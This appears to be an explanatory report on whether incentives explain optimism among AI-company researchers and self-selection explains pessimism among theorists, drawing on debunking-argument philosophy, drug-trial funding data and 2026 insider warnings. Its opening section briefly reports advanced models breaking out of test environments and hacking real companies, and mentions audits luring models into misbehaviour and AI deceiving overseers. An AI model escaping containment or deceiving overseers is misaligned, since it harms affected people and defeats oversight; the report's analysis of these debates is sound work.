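# Explaining away AI optimism and pessimism: incentives, self-selection and what such arguments can show

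## Who accuses whom of what, and what is a debunking argument?

AI alignment is the problem of making artificial intelligence systems reliably do what people intend. Researchers disagree about how hard this will be for systems much more capable than today's, and some think human survival depends on the answer. They also argue about why others hold the views they do. Critics attribute the optimism of people at AI companies to money, and the pessimism of people outside those companies to their social circles. In this report, the first-order question is how hard alignment will be, as distinct from why people answer that question as they do.

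An optimist here is someone who thinks that methods like today's, improved step by step, will probably be enough. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) argues that companies can release a system, see what goes wrong and fix it, as the makers of cars and aeroplanes did. It credits this process with making OpenAI's language models much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Jan Leike, who leads the alignment science team at the AI company Anthropic, gives more specific evidence in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026). He describes automated audits in which one model tries to lure another into misbehaving and a third model judges the result. Anthropic's models did much better on these audits in November 2025 than in May, and one kind of misbehaviour, which Leike calls agentic misalignment, fell to roughly zero after fairly simple additions to the training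 data. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (November 2026) mentions reports of advanced models that broke out of their test environments and hacked real companies, so the record across the industry is more mixed than those audits suggest.

A pessimist thinks such methods will probably fail. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit long associated with this view, told TVW that building superintelligent AI with current methods and understanding would go catastrophically wrong. His colleagues Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give two main reasons in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The first is that training shapes a system's motives in ways its makers cannot predict. The second is that engineers can test their ideas only on AI too weak to take over, but the ideas must work the first time on AI strong enough to do so. Barnett and colleagues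 deny that there is a sharp line between weak and strong AI. They see a long middle stretch between a powerless system and one that could conquer the world, in which people can watch for trouble and correct it. Their example is Microsoft, which nobody can simply switch off but which cannot wipe out humanity.

Some researchers at AI companies are very worried about alignment, so it is only roughly true that the optimists are lab researchers, who train or study models inside an AI company, and the pessimists are theorists, whose view of alignment rests mainly on conceptual argument. Evan Hubinger leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests its alignment work. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025) says he finds current models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about later ones. He thinks alignment could easily be as hard as the Apollo programme, which falls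 between the steam engine and P versus NP, a famous open problem in mathematics, on a scale of difficulty drawn up by Chris Olah. He also thinks nobody has yet seen much evidence to rule this out. Leike, though optimistic, calls overseeing systems whose actions humans can no longer follow an unsolved problem. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. When a researcher quit Anthropic in September 2026 and said that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone, a senior colleague publicly agreed, as Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman (2026) reported in *'Gambling with our lives'*.

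Not everyone outside the companies is pessimistic, either. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8% in January 2026, and Transformer notes that the lower figure assumes no further progress on alignment. It is debatable whether 5% counts as optimism. "Optimist" and "pessimist" describe what people expect of the methods, and many optimists in this sense still see a risk that would be intolerable in any other industry.

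*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used language models to extract the premises behind 1,943 conclusions that speakers drew on the Lex Fridman podcast, 209 of them about existential risk from AI. The study then paired each optimistic conclusion about existential risk with each pessimistic one from a different speaker. In 82% of the pairs, nobody could consistently hold both conclusions. The speakers disagreed about forecasts and about what causes what, but rarely about current facts. For example, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist and an optimist, and the pessimist Roman Yampolskiy agree on the present state of the technology and both regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about how fast capability will arrive and whether anyone could recover from a failure. Podcast guests are an unusual sample, and Koçak and colleagues make no claim about why speakers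 argue as they do. But nobody can check such forecasts today, which probably helps explain why people argue about the forecaster instead.

### The charges

The incentive charge is the claim that lab researchers are optimistic because their pay, careers and standing depend on it. Scholl (2024), in *Pay risk evaluators in cash, not equity*, points out that AI companies pay nearly all their staff substantially in equity, including the people who decide whether a new model is safe to release. That equity will probably lose value if the company stops releasing models, so employees responsible for raising safety concerns stand to lose a lot of money if they do. Scholl alleges a conflict of interest, which is a weaker claim than the incentive charge because it doesn't require that the money has changed what people believe.

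The self-selection charge is that theorists are pessimistic because people who are already worried join, and stay in, the community that studies the risk. In 2023 the forecaster Nuño Sempere explained why estimates such as an 80% chance of doom by 2070 made him uneasy. He observed that a small and intelligent community had spent a long time producing arguments about the danger, while no community had put the same effort into counterarguments. One of the forecasters he quotes compares this with Christian apologetics (the reasoned defence of Christian doctrine), where full-time defenders so outnumber full-time critics that they seem to be winning even to a fair-minded reader.

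The contact charge is the claim that theorists stay pessimistic because they rarely encounter evidence from real systems that could correct them. Barnett and colleagues complain that Yudkowsky and Soares's main chapter on misalignment offers a fictional dialogue between aliens and some vignettes about an imaginary AI company, but almost no research on actual models. Yudkowsky and Soares do list real cases of misbehaving chatbots in an online appendix, though their critics think these cases look human rather than alien. Optimists aren't the only ones who make this complaint. The essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, whose author thinks the alignment problem is real and unsolved, also criticizes "blue-sky theory, pretty disconnected from actual ML models".

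### The form of a debunking argument

People who press these charges are making debunking arguments, which are arguments that a belief deserves less confidence because of how someone came to hold it. In an example from *Debunking arguments* (Korman, 2019), you believe a book you have been reading about events on a distant planet, then learn that the author wrote it as fiction and had no information about any distant planet. You should stop believing what you read, even though you have learned nothing new about the planet.

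Kahane's *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011) sets out the general form of a debunking argument in two premises and a conclusion. S is any person, p is any claim, and X is the process the debunker has in mind.

- Causal premise: X explains S's belief that p.
- Epistemic premise: X is an off-track process.
- Conclusion: S's belief that p is unjustified.

A process is off-track if it would have produced the same belief whether or not the belief was true. Kahane's plainest case is someone who decides what to believe by flipping a coin. Most off-track processes are less random. Kahane describes a doting mother who thinks whatever her son does is admirable, and who would think so even if he did the opposite. Self-interest can work in the same way, and Kahane adds that vanity and pessimism can too.

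Here is the incentive charge in that form:

- Causal premise: the dependence of their pay, careers and standing on optimism explains why lab researchers believe that today's methods will probably suffice.
- Epistemic premise: that dependence would have led them to the same belief whether or not the methods will suffice.
- Conclusion: their belief that the methods will probably suffice is unjustified.

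This charge goes beyond noting that lab researchers own shares. Its causal premise is that the shares, or the career, explain what the researchers believe. A case from 2026 shows how easily people overlook this. Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation from Anthropic made the news that September, kept his stock in OpenAI, a former employer. NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* reports that the Stanford political scientist Robert Reich pressed him on whether this undermined his credibility. The stock may well make Coxon look inconsistent, but it can't support a debunking argument, because a stake in OpenAI gives him a reason to play danger down and so can't explain why he believes in it.

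The self-selection charge takes a little more care:

- Causal premise: theorists largely agree that today's methods will probably fail because people who already thought so joined the field and stayed, while people who thought otherwise went elsewhere.
- Epistemic premise: that sorting would have produced the same agreement whether or not the methods will fail.
- Conclusion: the agreement among theorists is no reason to believe that the methods will fail.

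Sorting explains who is in a group but not how any one member came to be worried, and some may have had excellent reasons before they joined. If the argument succeeds, an outsider should give less weight to the fact that so many informed people agree. Philosophers have made the same argument about their own profession. Most of them think Robert Nozick's "experience machine", an imaginary device that could give you any pleasant experience you liked, refutes the view that only pleasure matters. Kahane reports Tim Mulgan's reply that many undergraduates find the example unconvincing and that, unsurprisingly, few of those students go on to become professional philosophers. To debunk a particular theorist's belief, a critic also needs a premise about what caused that person to hold it. The contact charge could supply one if the theorist has kept the belief only because it was never tested against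 evidence from real systems.

Both premises need evidence, and the conditions for establishing them are stricter than the people who trade these charges usually allow.

### The genetic fallacy and Bulverism

An old objection to debunking arguments is that they commit the genetic fallacy, the mistake of accepting or dismissing a claim solely because of where it came from. Kahane gives the example of a medical speculation that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease said to cause self-loathing. Even if the speculation is correct, Marx's claims about alienation are as good or bad as they were before, and a critic still has to find something wrong with his reasons.

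In 1941 C. S. Lewis gave the name "Bulverism" to a kind of debunking argument that assumes an opponent is wrong and then explains the error psychologically. He named it after an imaginary inventor, Ezekiel Bulver, who discovered it at the age of five, when he heard his mother dismiss his father's argument about triangles by telling him that he only said so because he was a man. Lewis objected that psychology can't show whether a belief is wrong. If a man does his accounts and concludes that he has plenty of money, someone has to check the sum to find out whether this is wishful thinking. His wishes are relevant only if the sum is wrong, in which case they may help to explain the mistake.

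Much of what the two camps say about each other is Bulverism in this sense. Critics who answer Leike by mentioning his employer have not examined the audits, and those who answer Yudkowsky and Soares by mentioning their social circle have not addressed whether engineers will get a second try.

Not every debunking argument is a fallacy, though. If a porter says that the station clock stopped on Tuesday, a passenger can reasonably distrust its reading and look for another clock. Lewis's example works so well because anyone can add up the accounts. Most people who hear claims about alignment cannot check them that way, and the hardest part to check concerns systems that nobody has built. They rely on other people's judgement, so it matters how those people reached it.

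In *Evolutionary debunking arguments against theism, reconsidered*, Jong and Visala discuss the same objection to debunking arguments against religious belief. At first sight, they write, such arguments confuse the context of discovery (how someone came upon an idea) with the context of justification (what supports it). They then ask whether a debunking argument has to make that mistake, and Kahane thinks it does not. As a rule, we should assess the reasons for a claim and not the biography of the person making it, but he sees no conflict between that rule and the fact that a belief's origin can, under the right conditions, weaken or remove its justification.

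### Undercutting and rebutting

How much a successful debunking argument achieves depends on whether it gives an undercutting or a rebutting reason. Suppose a friend tells you that the chemist's is open until nine, and you then find out that she was reading last year's notice. This gives you an undercutting reason, which removes the support her word gave the claim and leaves you not knowing when the shop shuts. If you instead walk past at half past eight and find the shop dark and the door locked, you have a rebutting reason, which supports the opposite of what she told you.

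Debunking arguments of Kahane's kind provide what he calls an "undermining defeater". They can show that someone is not justified in believing p, but they do not by themselves show that p is false. As Korman points out, the beliefs in question may still be entirely accurate by chance. The forecaster who compared AI risk to Christian apologetics conceded this, recalling that defenders of evolution once had a similarly large stock of arguments against creationists, and were right.

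To rebut a belief, a debunker would have to show that the process behind it tends to produce false beliefs. Jong and Visala consider arguments of this type, which appeal to "falsehood-tracking" processes instead of off-track ones. For example, if a clock is always exactly an hour slow, its reading is evidence that the time is something else. Someone using the incentive charge this way would have to claim that lab researchers are wrong about alignment more often than people with no information at all. That is a much stronger claim than that their pay would have made them optimistic in any case.

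Suppose the incentive charge succeeds completely. A listener who was optimistic only because lab researchers were has lost her reason for optimism but gained no reason to think that alignment will fail. If the self-selection charge also succeeds, she cannot rely on the agreement among theorists either. Kahane points out that debunking explanations may be available for both sides of a dispute, though he allows that debunking the belief in p can raise the standing of its opposite relative to p. Korman sees debunking as useful to someone who already has an independent argument for a conclusion, because it can undermine whatever was making people resist that conclusion. A pessimist with a good argument that engineers will get only one try could use the incentive charge to remove the reassurance that lab researchers offer. A listener would then have to judge whether engineers will get only one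 try.

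## Do money and careers explain optimism inside AI companies?

People who attribute optimism inside AI companies to incentives usually have money in mind, but working at an AI company could be linked to optimism about alignment in at least four ways. Equity and career pressure might change what employees believe. Hiring and attrition might leave a company full of people who were never worried, without changing anyone's mind. And some employees think their company has to stay in the lead to do any good, which gives them a reason to keep building AI even if they expect alignment to be hard.

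### Four mechanisms

Suppose a safety evaluator owns $2 million of shares in her employer and would lose $400,000 if it withheld its next model. She might see the danger clearly and recommend release anyway, in which case the money has corrupted her conduct but not her judgement. Or she might underestimate the danger, for example because she accepts reassuring test results immediately but insists on rerunning alarming ones. The argument that incentives explain optimism is about this second effect, on her judgement. Money can affect judgement most when the evidence is ambiguous, and evidence about systems that nobody has built yet is very ambiguous.

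An employee without equity can still feel career pressure, because she may worry about annoying her managers or losing influence over the next decision. She may also face social pressure outside the office. Zershaaneh Qureshi, introducing an interview with the writer Jasmine Sun, reports that "doomer" has become the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley, where people use it for a pessimist who distrusts technology and lacks initiative. Companies seem to rarely fire people for their fears. One OpenAI employee, writing on an online forum, could think of only one person whom the company had arguably fired for acting on beliefs about extinction risk, and called the circumstances complicated. In this employee's experience, most of the worried people who left had felt sidelined or unhappy.

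Such pressure may affect what people say more than what they think. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes a resignation statement in which Jacob Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. If he is right, outsiders should be wary of calm public statements from these people, but critics can't explain away their optimism, because they aren't optimists.

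Hiring and attrition are a separate issue. The same OpenAI employee says that many people who worry about extinction refuse to join the company, and that the work is often so stressful for those who care most that they leave. OpenAI has roughly doubled in size every year, and many recruits come from large technology firms with no strong view on where AI is heading and treat the work as a job. This is the self-selection charge in reverse, and it has the same limits. Worried employees who leave don't always leave the industry. Gold and colleagues recall that Anthropic began when OpenAI employees who were concerned about safety left to start a rival. A poll of either company today would partly measure which kind of person it had attracted.

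The argument for staying in the lead rests on the premise that somebody will build very powerful AI whatever any one company does. A leading company can use its standing to push for good policy and can pay for safety research. It can also take cheap precautions that a less careful rival wouldn't bother with, showing others that those precautions are cheap. A bankrupt company can do none of this, so on this view a responsible company should accept some risk from its own models to stay in business. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, which he finds absurdly high, and says he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the danger. His remarks appear in SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech article about a series of interviews with insiders.

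A convinced pessimist could accept every step of that argument, so working at an AI company is poor evidence that someone is relaxed about alignment. One weakness of the argument is that employees of several competing companies each believe their own company would use its power best, and they can't all be right. SMARTmania reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, also thinks the companies exaggerate how much of their problem is coordination, and that they could simply stop on their own. Money may well play a part here, because the belief that a company deserves to win suits anyone who owns its shares.

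### The proposal to pay evaluators in cash

Scholl's 2024 proposal, which people who make the incentive charge often borrow from, concerns only equity. Scholl observes that early debates about AI risk dealt with elaborate safety schemes, such as building AI that only answers questions or keeping it sealed in a box. He thinks the conflict of interest that equity creates is a far more basic failure, and he proposes paying cash instead of equity to the people responsible for sounding the alarm. He suspects that alignment is hard, but he points out that even if it turns out to be easy, survival may still depend on getting the basics right. An optimist can therefore accept the proposal without conceding that alignment is hard.

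The best objection raised when he published it is that equity can make a warning more credible. If an evaluator who holds shares recommends against release, her colleagues know that it will cost her money, as it will cost them. They may also listen more readily to an ordinary member of the company than to someone who seems to belong to a separate safety tribe. The reply was that a company should act on a risk estimate according to rules fixed beforehand, and that if the outcome depends on how loyal the evaluator seems, its risk management process is already broken. That is true, but companies do have broken processes, and the objector had those in mind. Even so, the objector still favoured cash. An evaluator's sacrifice can help persuade her colleagues only if she decides to recommend against release, and equity might stop her from doing so.

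One reader of the proposal estimated that large AI companies paid mid-level engineers and researchers $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity. Replacing that equity with cash for a thousand people would cost roughly $600 million a year. But Scholl wants to change pay only for people who evaluate risk, who are a small fraction of the staff. It is harder to decide who belongs in that group. Safety researchers and the red-teamers who attack models to find their weaknesses are the obvious candidates, but the company's leaders make the final decision and usually own the most equity. Paying the red team in cash while still paying the chief executive in shares would therefore leave the larger part of the problem in place.

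### Joe Carlsmith's equity

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher known for his work on existential risk from AI, moved to Anthropic in November 2025 to work on the character of its model, Claude. When he announced the move, he said he would try to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave the company or see its equity lose value, but he recognised that some risk of distorted incentives would remain.

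Scholl asked why Carlsmith felt comfortable taking the equity at all. Someone who evaluates Claude's character might conclude that further training or deployment is unsafe, and a very basic precaution is to make sure they won't lose a huge sum if they do. Carlsmith had mentioned that he already held shares in other companies whose value depends on AI. Scholl thought it would be better to sell those too, but considered them a lesser problem because an employee has far more influence over the value of his own employer than over that of other companies.

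Carlsmith granted that holding equity would create a real conflict of interest. It could bias a shareholder's beliefs, and, separately, the best decision for a shareholder may not be the best one for the world. He didn't want either problem to affect his work. He thought refusing equity would go a long way towards preventing this, though a cash salary can bias people too. Refusing would also let outsiders see that he didn't have the bias, but he cared more about whether he actually had it. He weighed these reasons against the amount of money involved. He could give much of it away, and it would also buy security, the freedom to fund his own projects, help for his family and perhaps the means to raise children. He was open about giving weight to these things as well as to the good of the world. He provisionally decided to take the equity, keep thinking and talking to colleagues as he learned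 the job, and give it up later if he changed his mind.

He was also unsure what the general rule should be. A company could pay everyone in cash, or it could pay only its safety staff in cash and keep their total pay level with everyone else's. If it does neither, individuals have to deal with the problem themselves. Expecting safety staff to turn down most of their pay would make safety work less attractive than work on making models more capable, especially to good researchers who care about both safety and money.

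Another Anthropic employee then defended holding equity on different grounds. The employee had made a legally binding pledge to give half of it to charity, and said they had never noticed the share price when arguing internally for things that would cost the company money. As someone pointed out, the employee's word is weak evidence, because people are often unaware of what influences them. The employee agreed that outsiders had no reason to be convinced.

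Two of the employee's other arguments are better. The first is that altruistic employees would want Anthropic's share price to rise even if the company paid them entirely in cash. Anthropic matched early employees' donations three to one on up to half of their equity, so a great deal of money for good causes depends on the company's success. The second is that friends and colleagues distort people's judgement far more than equity does. The employee guessed that a decision like whether to live in Berkeley or San Francisco matters at least ten times as much as equity.

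Nobody in the exchange had data on this, but the guess is plausible, and it applies to pessimists too, since they also have friends and colleagues. But it is a weak reason to keep the equity. If a person's surroundings already push her towards one answer, a financial push in the same direction makes matters worse, and the money is easier to change than the surroundings. Whatever one thinks of Carlsmith, the central point seems to me to be Scholl's last one, that it will probably never be obvious in any given case that human survival is at stake. People who would never knowingly trade lives for money can still rationalise their choices when the facts are unclear.

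### How responsible employees can make up an irresponsible company

All of this concerns individuals. But a company might take unacceptable risks even if every employee would rather it didn't and nobody's beliefs were biased.

A company that cares only about its finances would treat bankruptcy and the end of the world as equally bad, because its shares would be worth nothing in both cases. If racing ahead carried a 5% chance of destroying the world, going slowly carried a 10% chance of bankruptcy, and there were no other risks, the company would race. It would do so even though killing everybody is far worse than putting some people out of work.

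A company's employees might object to a dangerous project, but the company can get around this in several ways. It can pay them enough, or hire people who don't believe in the danger, who are shy about speaking up, or whose circumstances make it hard to refuse an instruction. It can also rely on employees failing to coordinate. Suppose that ten engineers would all prefer to go slowly. If one of them refuses to work on a risky model, she loses her job and the company hires a slightly less skilled replacement, which delays the project by perhaps a few weeks. Each engineer can reasonably decide that such a short delay isn't worth losing her job, although the project would stop if all ten refused together. Finally, a company can divide up information. If the people who understand the danger sit in an isolated team with a small budget, everyone else can work in good conscience.

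A company can filter out worried people without anyone planning it. It may hire for "culture fit" without noticing that worried candidates rarely seem to fit, and underfunded safety researchers may leave of their own accord. Companies that happen to work this way are also more likely to survive competition. This argument shows only that decent people can make up a reckless company, not how far any real company works like that. It is also too easy to extend. If an investigation finds that a company doesn't screen out worried applicants, a critic can always suggest that it does so in some less direct way.

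An AI company may behave recklessly even if its researchers haven't fooled themselves about alignment. Its recklessness therefore doesn't show that incentives have biased their views, though people often infer one from the other. For the same reason, outsiders can't take much comfort from meeting those researchers and finding them thoughtful and sincere.

### Sponsored drug trials and industry toxicologists

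Other fields have proper data on whether pay can change expert judgement, and the largest body of evidence comes from medicine. In a 2017 review for Cochrane, an organisation that compiles medical evidence, Andreas Lundh and colleagues collected 75 papers comparing drug or device studies sponsored by industry with studies that had other funding. The sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 in every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, we would expect about 64 in every 100 sponsored studies to find the same.

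Two further results are more interesting for AI. The sponsored studies were no worse by the usual measures of quality, and they were somewhat better at blinding, which means hiding from patients and doctors who is receiving which treatment. A reviewer checking for standard methodological faults would therefore have missed whatever produced the favourable results. A sponsor can, for instance, compare its drug with a weak dose of a competitor's, or leave an awkward study unpublished. Sponsored studies were also less likely than independent ones to have conclusions that agreed with their own results, with a ratio of 0.83. That looks like a change in judgement, since the authors had the same numbers as their readers.

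Something similar could happen with the automated audits that Leike cites as grounds for optimism. Anthropic designs its audits, runs them on its own models and decides what to publish. An outsider could find no fault in any individual audit and still wonder which tests the company didn't run. The size of the effect doesn't carry over, though. Lundh and colleagues compared studies that measured how existing products affected patients, and some of the difference may arise because companies pay for trials of drugs they already have good reason to think will work. There is no corresponding set of independent trials on superintelligent AI. The finding closest to the charge about incentives, on whether sponsored studies underreport harm, was also inconclusive. Only a handful of papers had compared reports of harm, and the ratio of 1.37 had a confidence interval from 0.64 to 2.93, which is compatible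 with a large bias or with none.

Toxicology offers a closer parallel because toxicologists, like alignment researchers, have to extrapolate. They test chemicals on animals, usually at high doses, to judge what low doses will do to people. In *Intuitive Toxicology* (1992), Nancy Kraus, Torbjörn Malmfors and Paul Slovic surveyed members of the US-based Society of Toxicology and the general public. Toxicologists employed in industry regarded chemicals as more benign than those in universities and government did, although they had similar training and could read the same journals. Toxicologists were also sharply divided over how well animal studies predict effects on humans. Experts have room to disagree in line with their employers when the science is unsettled, and the science of aligning superintelligence is far less settled than toxicology.

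A survey like this can't show that the salaries changed anyone's mind. Toxicologists who already thought chemicals fairly safe may have been happier to work for chemical companies, while the anxious ones stayed in universities. To find out whether the job changed their views, researchers would need to question the same people before and after they took it. A similar study of AI could ask graduate students how hard they expect alignment to be, then ask them again two years after some have joined AI companies and others have become academics. If the groups differed from the outset, that would point to who joins the companies. If they diverged later, that would point to money, colleagues or what the lab researchers had learned from working on the models, and separating those would take further work.

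Comparing AI directly with these other industries is also risky, because AI companies employ people who say in public that the product might kill everyone, and pharmaceutical companies generally don't.

### What insiders said in 2026

Many people at AI companies voiced concern about AI in September 2026. After Coxon resigned, Hubinger wrote that Anthropic's people really do believe AI could kill all humans. He put the chance at more than 10% within a decade, and said the company had no plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another research team at Anthropic, agreed that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction. Fortune (2026) notes that he was speaking for himself, not the company. According to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026), Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI,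 posted around the same time that he was asking himself "for the first time" whether things were moving too fast, though he wasn't sure.

Marks reports that more senior employees are generally more concerned. If equity made people optimistic, we would expect the opposite, since senior employees tend to hold more of it. This is the evidence that counts most against the incentive explanation, but it is one person's impression, and senior employees differ from junior ones in more than their equity. Anthropic's most senior people include founders who left OpenAI because they were worried. Senior staff may also know more about what the next models can do. And they might be even more worried without the money.

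These statements also don't make the speakers pessimists, since an optimist about the methods can still put the chance of extinction at slightly over 10%. So the warnings refute the idea, which critics often have in mind, that AI companies are staffed by people who see no danger, but they don't show how many lab researchers are optimists or why.

Incentives explain what AI companies do better than they explain what people inside them believe. The New Republic's *Anthropic Insiders Casually Admit AI Could “Kill All Humans”* reports that Marks said developers press on despite their fears because of commercial incentives and because they worry a less responsible company will get there first. These developers still believe AI is dangerous, and money is one of the reasons they continue.

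Marks attached a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", that more than 1,000 research staff at leading AI companies had signed. They wanted the US government to support international work on tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The number of signatures means little without knowing how many people could have signed. A thousand would be a fifth of the research staff if the companies employ 5,000 between them, but only a twentieth if they employ 20,000. People who didn't sign may have disagreed, worried about how their managers would react, or never read the letter.

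Signing is also a smaller sacrifice than it might seem. The signatories asked for an arrangement among governments, and a slowdown that applies to every company hurts any one company's shares much less than stopping alone would. An optimist could also sign in good faith, since extra time is useful even if alignment goes well. The letter is good evidence that concern is widespread among the researchers and that they are willing to express it where their employers can see, but it is poor evidence of how hard they think alignment will be.

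Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. OpenAI asked departing employees to promise not to criticise it, and he refused, although he expected to forfeit equity that he estimated at about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI later gave up its claim to the equity, but he didn't know it would when he refused. This is a very clear case of testimony against interest, a statement that goes against what the speaker's incentives or community would favour, and it shows that money didn't determine what Kokotajlo believed.

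Coxon gave up less. According to TechSpot, he worked at OpenAI from July 2023 and moved to Anthropic only in July 2026. He left about two months later, so he can't have built up much of a stake there, and he kept his OpenAI stock. But he did give up a very well-paid job at 27. He told the BBC that the people still at the company are frightened, according to The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026). David Robinson, who had led the writing of the safety reports that accompany OpenAI's releases, also left in October, as Milmo (2026) reported in *OpenAI safety leader quits amid further expert warning*, and he called the company's culture "broken".

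People who leave AI companies are not a reliable sample of those who stay. A researcher who quits because she is bored, or because a rival has offered her more money, doesn't make the news. Palisade Research, a non-profit that largely agrees with Coxon, admits that its interview series, in which Nanda appears, has a similar problem. It found its subjects through personal contacts, members of safety teams were over-represented, and those who agreed to talk were mainly people with something to say. When SMARTmania wrote about the series, Palisade had released 12 of the 22 interviews it had filmed.

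The BBC looked for insiders who were sceptical of the warnings. Mesazhi's *Jo të gjithë punonjësit e AI-së besojnë*, an Albanian retelling of the BBC's report, describes several who had worked at companies including OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind. Some of them responded with "Lol" and "Haaaaaa". A former OpenAI employee who had known Coxon there found the new alarm exaggerated because it came with so little detail or evidence. Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, argued that there is no real evidence that models will inevitably pursue goals that lead to people's deaths. Rishub Jain, who spent seven years at DeepMind before founding a safety research company, said that people were laughing partly because the idea is so old, and that nobody at the AI companies had suddenly realised the previous week that AI might kill everyone.

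It isn't obvious that these optimists' pay depends on being relaxed, though a critic could say they are the people the incentive charge is about. Some of them no longer work for the companies in question, and Jain now makes his living from AI safety. They also gave reasons, and questioning their incentives doesn't answer Fraser's claim about the evidence. But they are a handful of people a journalist happened to reach, as are the frightened insiders. Coxon says the staff he knew are frightened, the BBC's sources say the staff they know aren't, and both may be describing their own friends accurately. The OpenAI employee who described most colleagues as people with a job to do, and no strong views about its consequences, may have come closest to describing the typical employee.

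To measure the effect of working at an AI company, someone would have to ask a random sample of employees, anonymously, and comparable researchers elsewhere the same questions. The organisation AI Impacts has run a broader survey, but only about a tenth of the people it contacted responded. Its 1,489 respondents put the chance that AI leads to human extinction or permanently and severely disempowers humanity at a median of 10% and a mean of 18%, as SMARTmania reports. The figures that Nanda and Hubinger gave start at about that median. Two people who chose to speak out can't represent the thousands who didn't, but their figures don't suggest that a salary from an AI company makes it impossible to believe in the danger.

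### Remedies that need no verdict

Several remedies would be sensible whether the optimists or the pessimists are right. The simplest is to pay evaluators in cash. This removes one reason for them to go easy on a model, and if they were never biased, the company loses very little. Cash pay would also need to cover whoever makes the decision, and it would not reduce career and social pressures. A variation suggested in response to Scholl is a "windfall" share that pays out only if AI turns out safely and greatly improves the world. This would align evaluators' interests with everyone else's, but someone would have to decide whether the world had improved enough to trigger the payout.

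It would be even easier for employees to disclose their financial interests. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, one of the people Palisade interviewed, invites viewers to be suspicious of her because the lab pays her. A useful declaration would be more specific, stating roughly how much of a person's wealth depends on their employer, how much they have pledged to charity, and whether they hold shares in other AI companies. Outsiders may still misinterpret this information. Some people already dismiss warnings from AI companies as marketing, and they would probably treat a large shareholding as proof of that.

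The third remedy is to bring in people who don't work for the company. In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to it. Anthropic has said that its evaluators will include staff from Faculty, an AI company owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Faculty's staff presumably won't lose a lot of money if Anthropic withholds a model. But Faculty may want to keep the work, and if Anthropic can choose and replace its evaluators, Faculty could lose a client if its staff keep finding problems. More than 100 people who work in AI have signed a separate letter asking that outside evaluators be "meaningfully independent" of the companies, according to Mesazhi. In practice that would mean settling who pays the evaluators, who can dismiss them, which models they can test and whether they can publish what they find.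 When the BBC asked Anthropic and OpenAI when the evaluators would start, neither gave a date.

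## Does self-selection into a worried community explain pessimism?

Almost everyone who works on alignment full-time chose to, and few people would choose it if they thought the problem was easy. We should therefore expect alignment researchers to be more worried than other people, however hard alignment is. Critics of the theorists tend to conflate three ways this could happen. Selection of people occurs when the people who join the field are the ones who were already worried. Selection of arguments occurs when a community searches harder for reasons to worry than for reasons not to, and passes on what it finds. Selection of stayers occurs when people who stop worrying leave, or stay and say little.

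An outsider can avoid the bias from who joins the community and who stays by ignoring how many researchers agree and reading the arguments herself. Selection of arguments would still mislead her, because she can read only the arguments that someone has thought of and written down.

### Who comes to the talk

In March 2026 Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him and raised counterarguments. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience before and after. They asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming nobody does much to restrain AI companies. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median before the talk was in the 40–60% band. When AI Impacts asked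 AI researchers a similar question in 2023, the median was 5%.

The extra assumption in the Harvard question probably raised the answers, and AI had advanced a good deal in the meantime. But the difference is still very large for a public lecture, which people could attend without being experts or wanting a job in AI safety. The lecture's frightening title seems to have been enough to attract people who were already worried.

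The talk also changed some minds. Afterwards the median was in the 60–80% band. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine gave a higher estimate and none gave a lower one. Of the ten self-described experts, two gave a lower estimate and none gave a higher one, but that is too few people to support any conclusion. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, whereas the audience had arrived about 34 points above the researchers' mean of 16.2%. Judging by these figures, the makeup of the audience mattered much more than the talk. The talk's effect may be even smaller, because people may feel some pressure to agree with a speaker they have just heard, and 40 people filled in the first questionnaire but not the second. If people who were unimpressed were more likely to skip the second, the remaining answers exaggerate the change.

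### Which arguments people find and pass on

In a 2023 post, Nuño Sempere focused mainly on the selection of arguments, which he thought happens both when people discover them and when they share them. A researcher who fears that AI will deceive its overseers may spend years working out how it could, while someone who finds the idea far-fetched is unlikely to put as much time into working out why it wouldn't. A worried reader forwards an alarming essay because she thinks lives depend on it, but few people feel the same urgency about an essay arguing that things will probably be fine. A newcomer could therefore judge every argument she sees fairly and still end up too worried, because she would never see the reassuring ones that nobody wrote. Sempere still considered the risk important.

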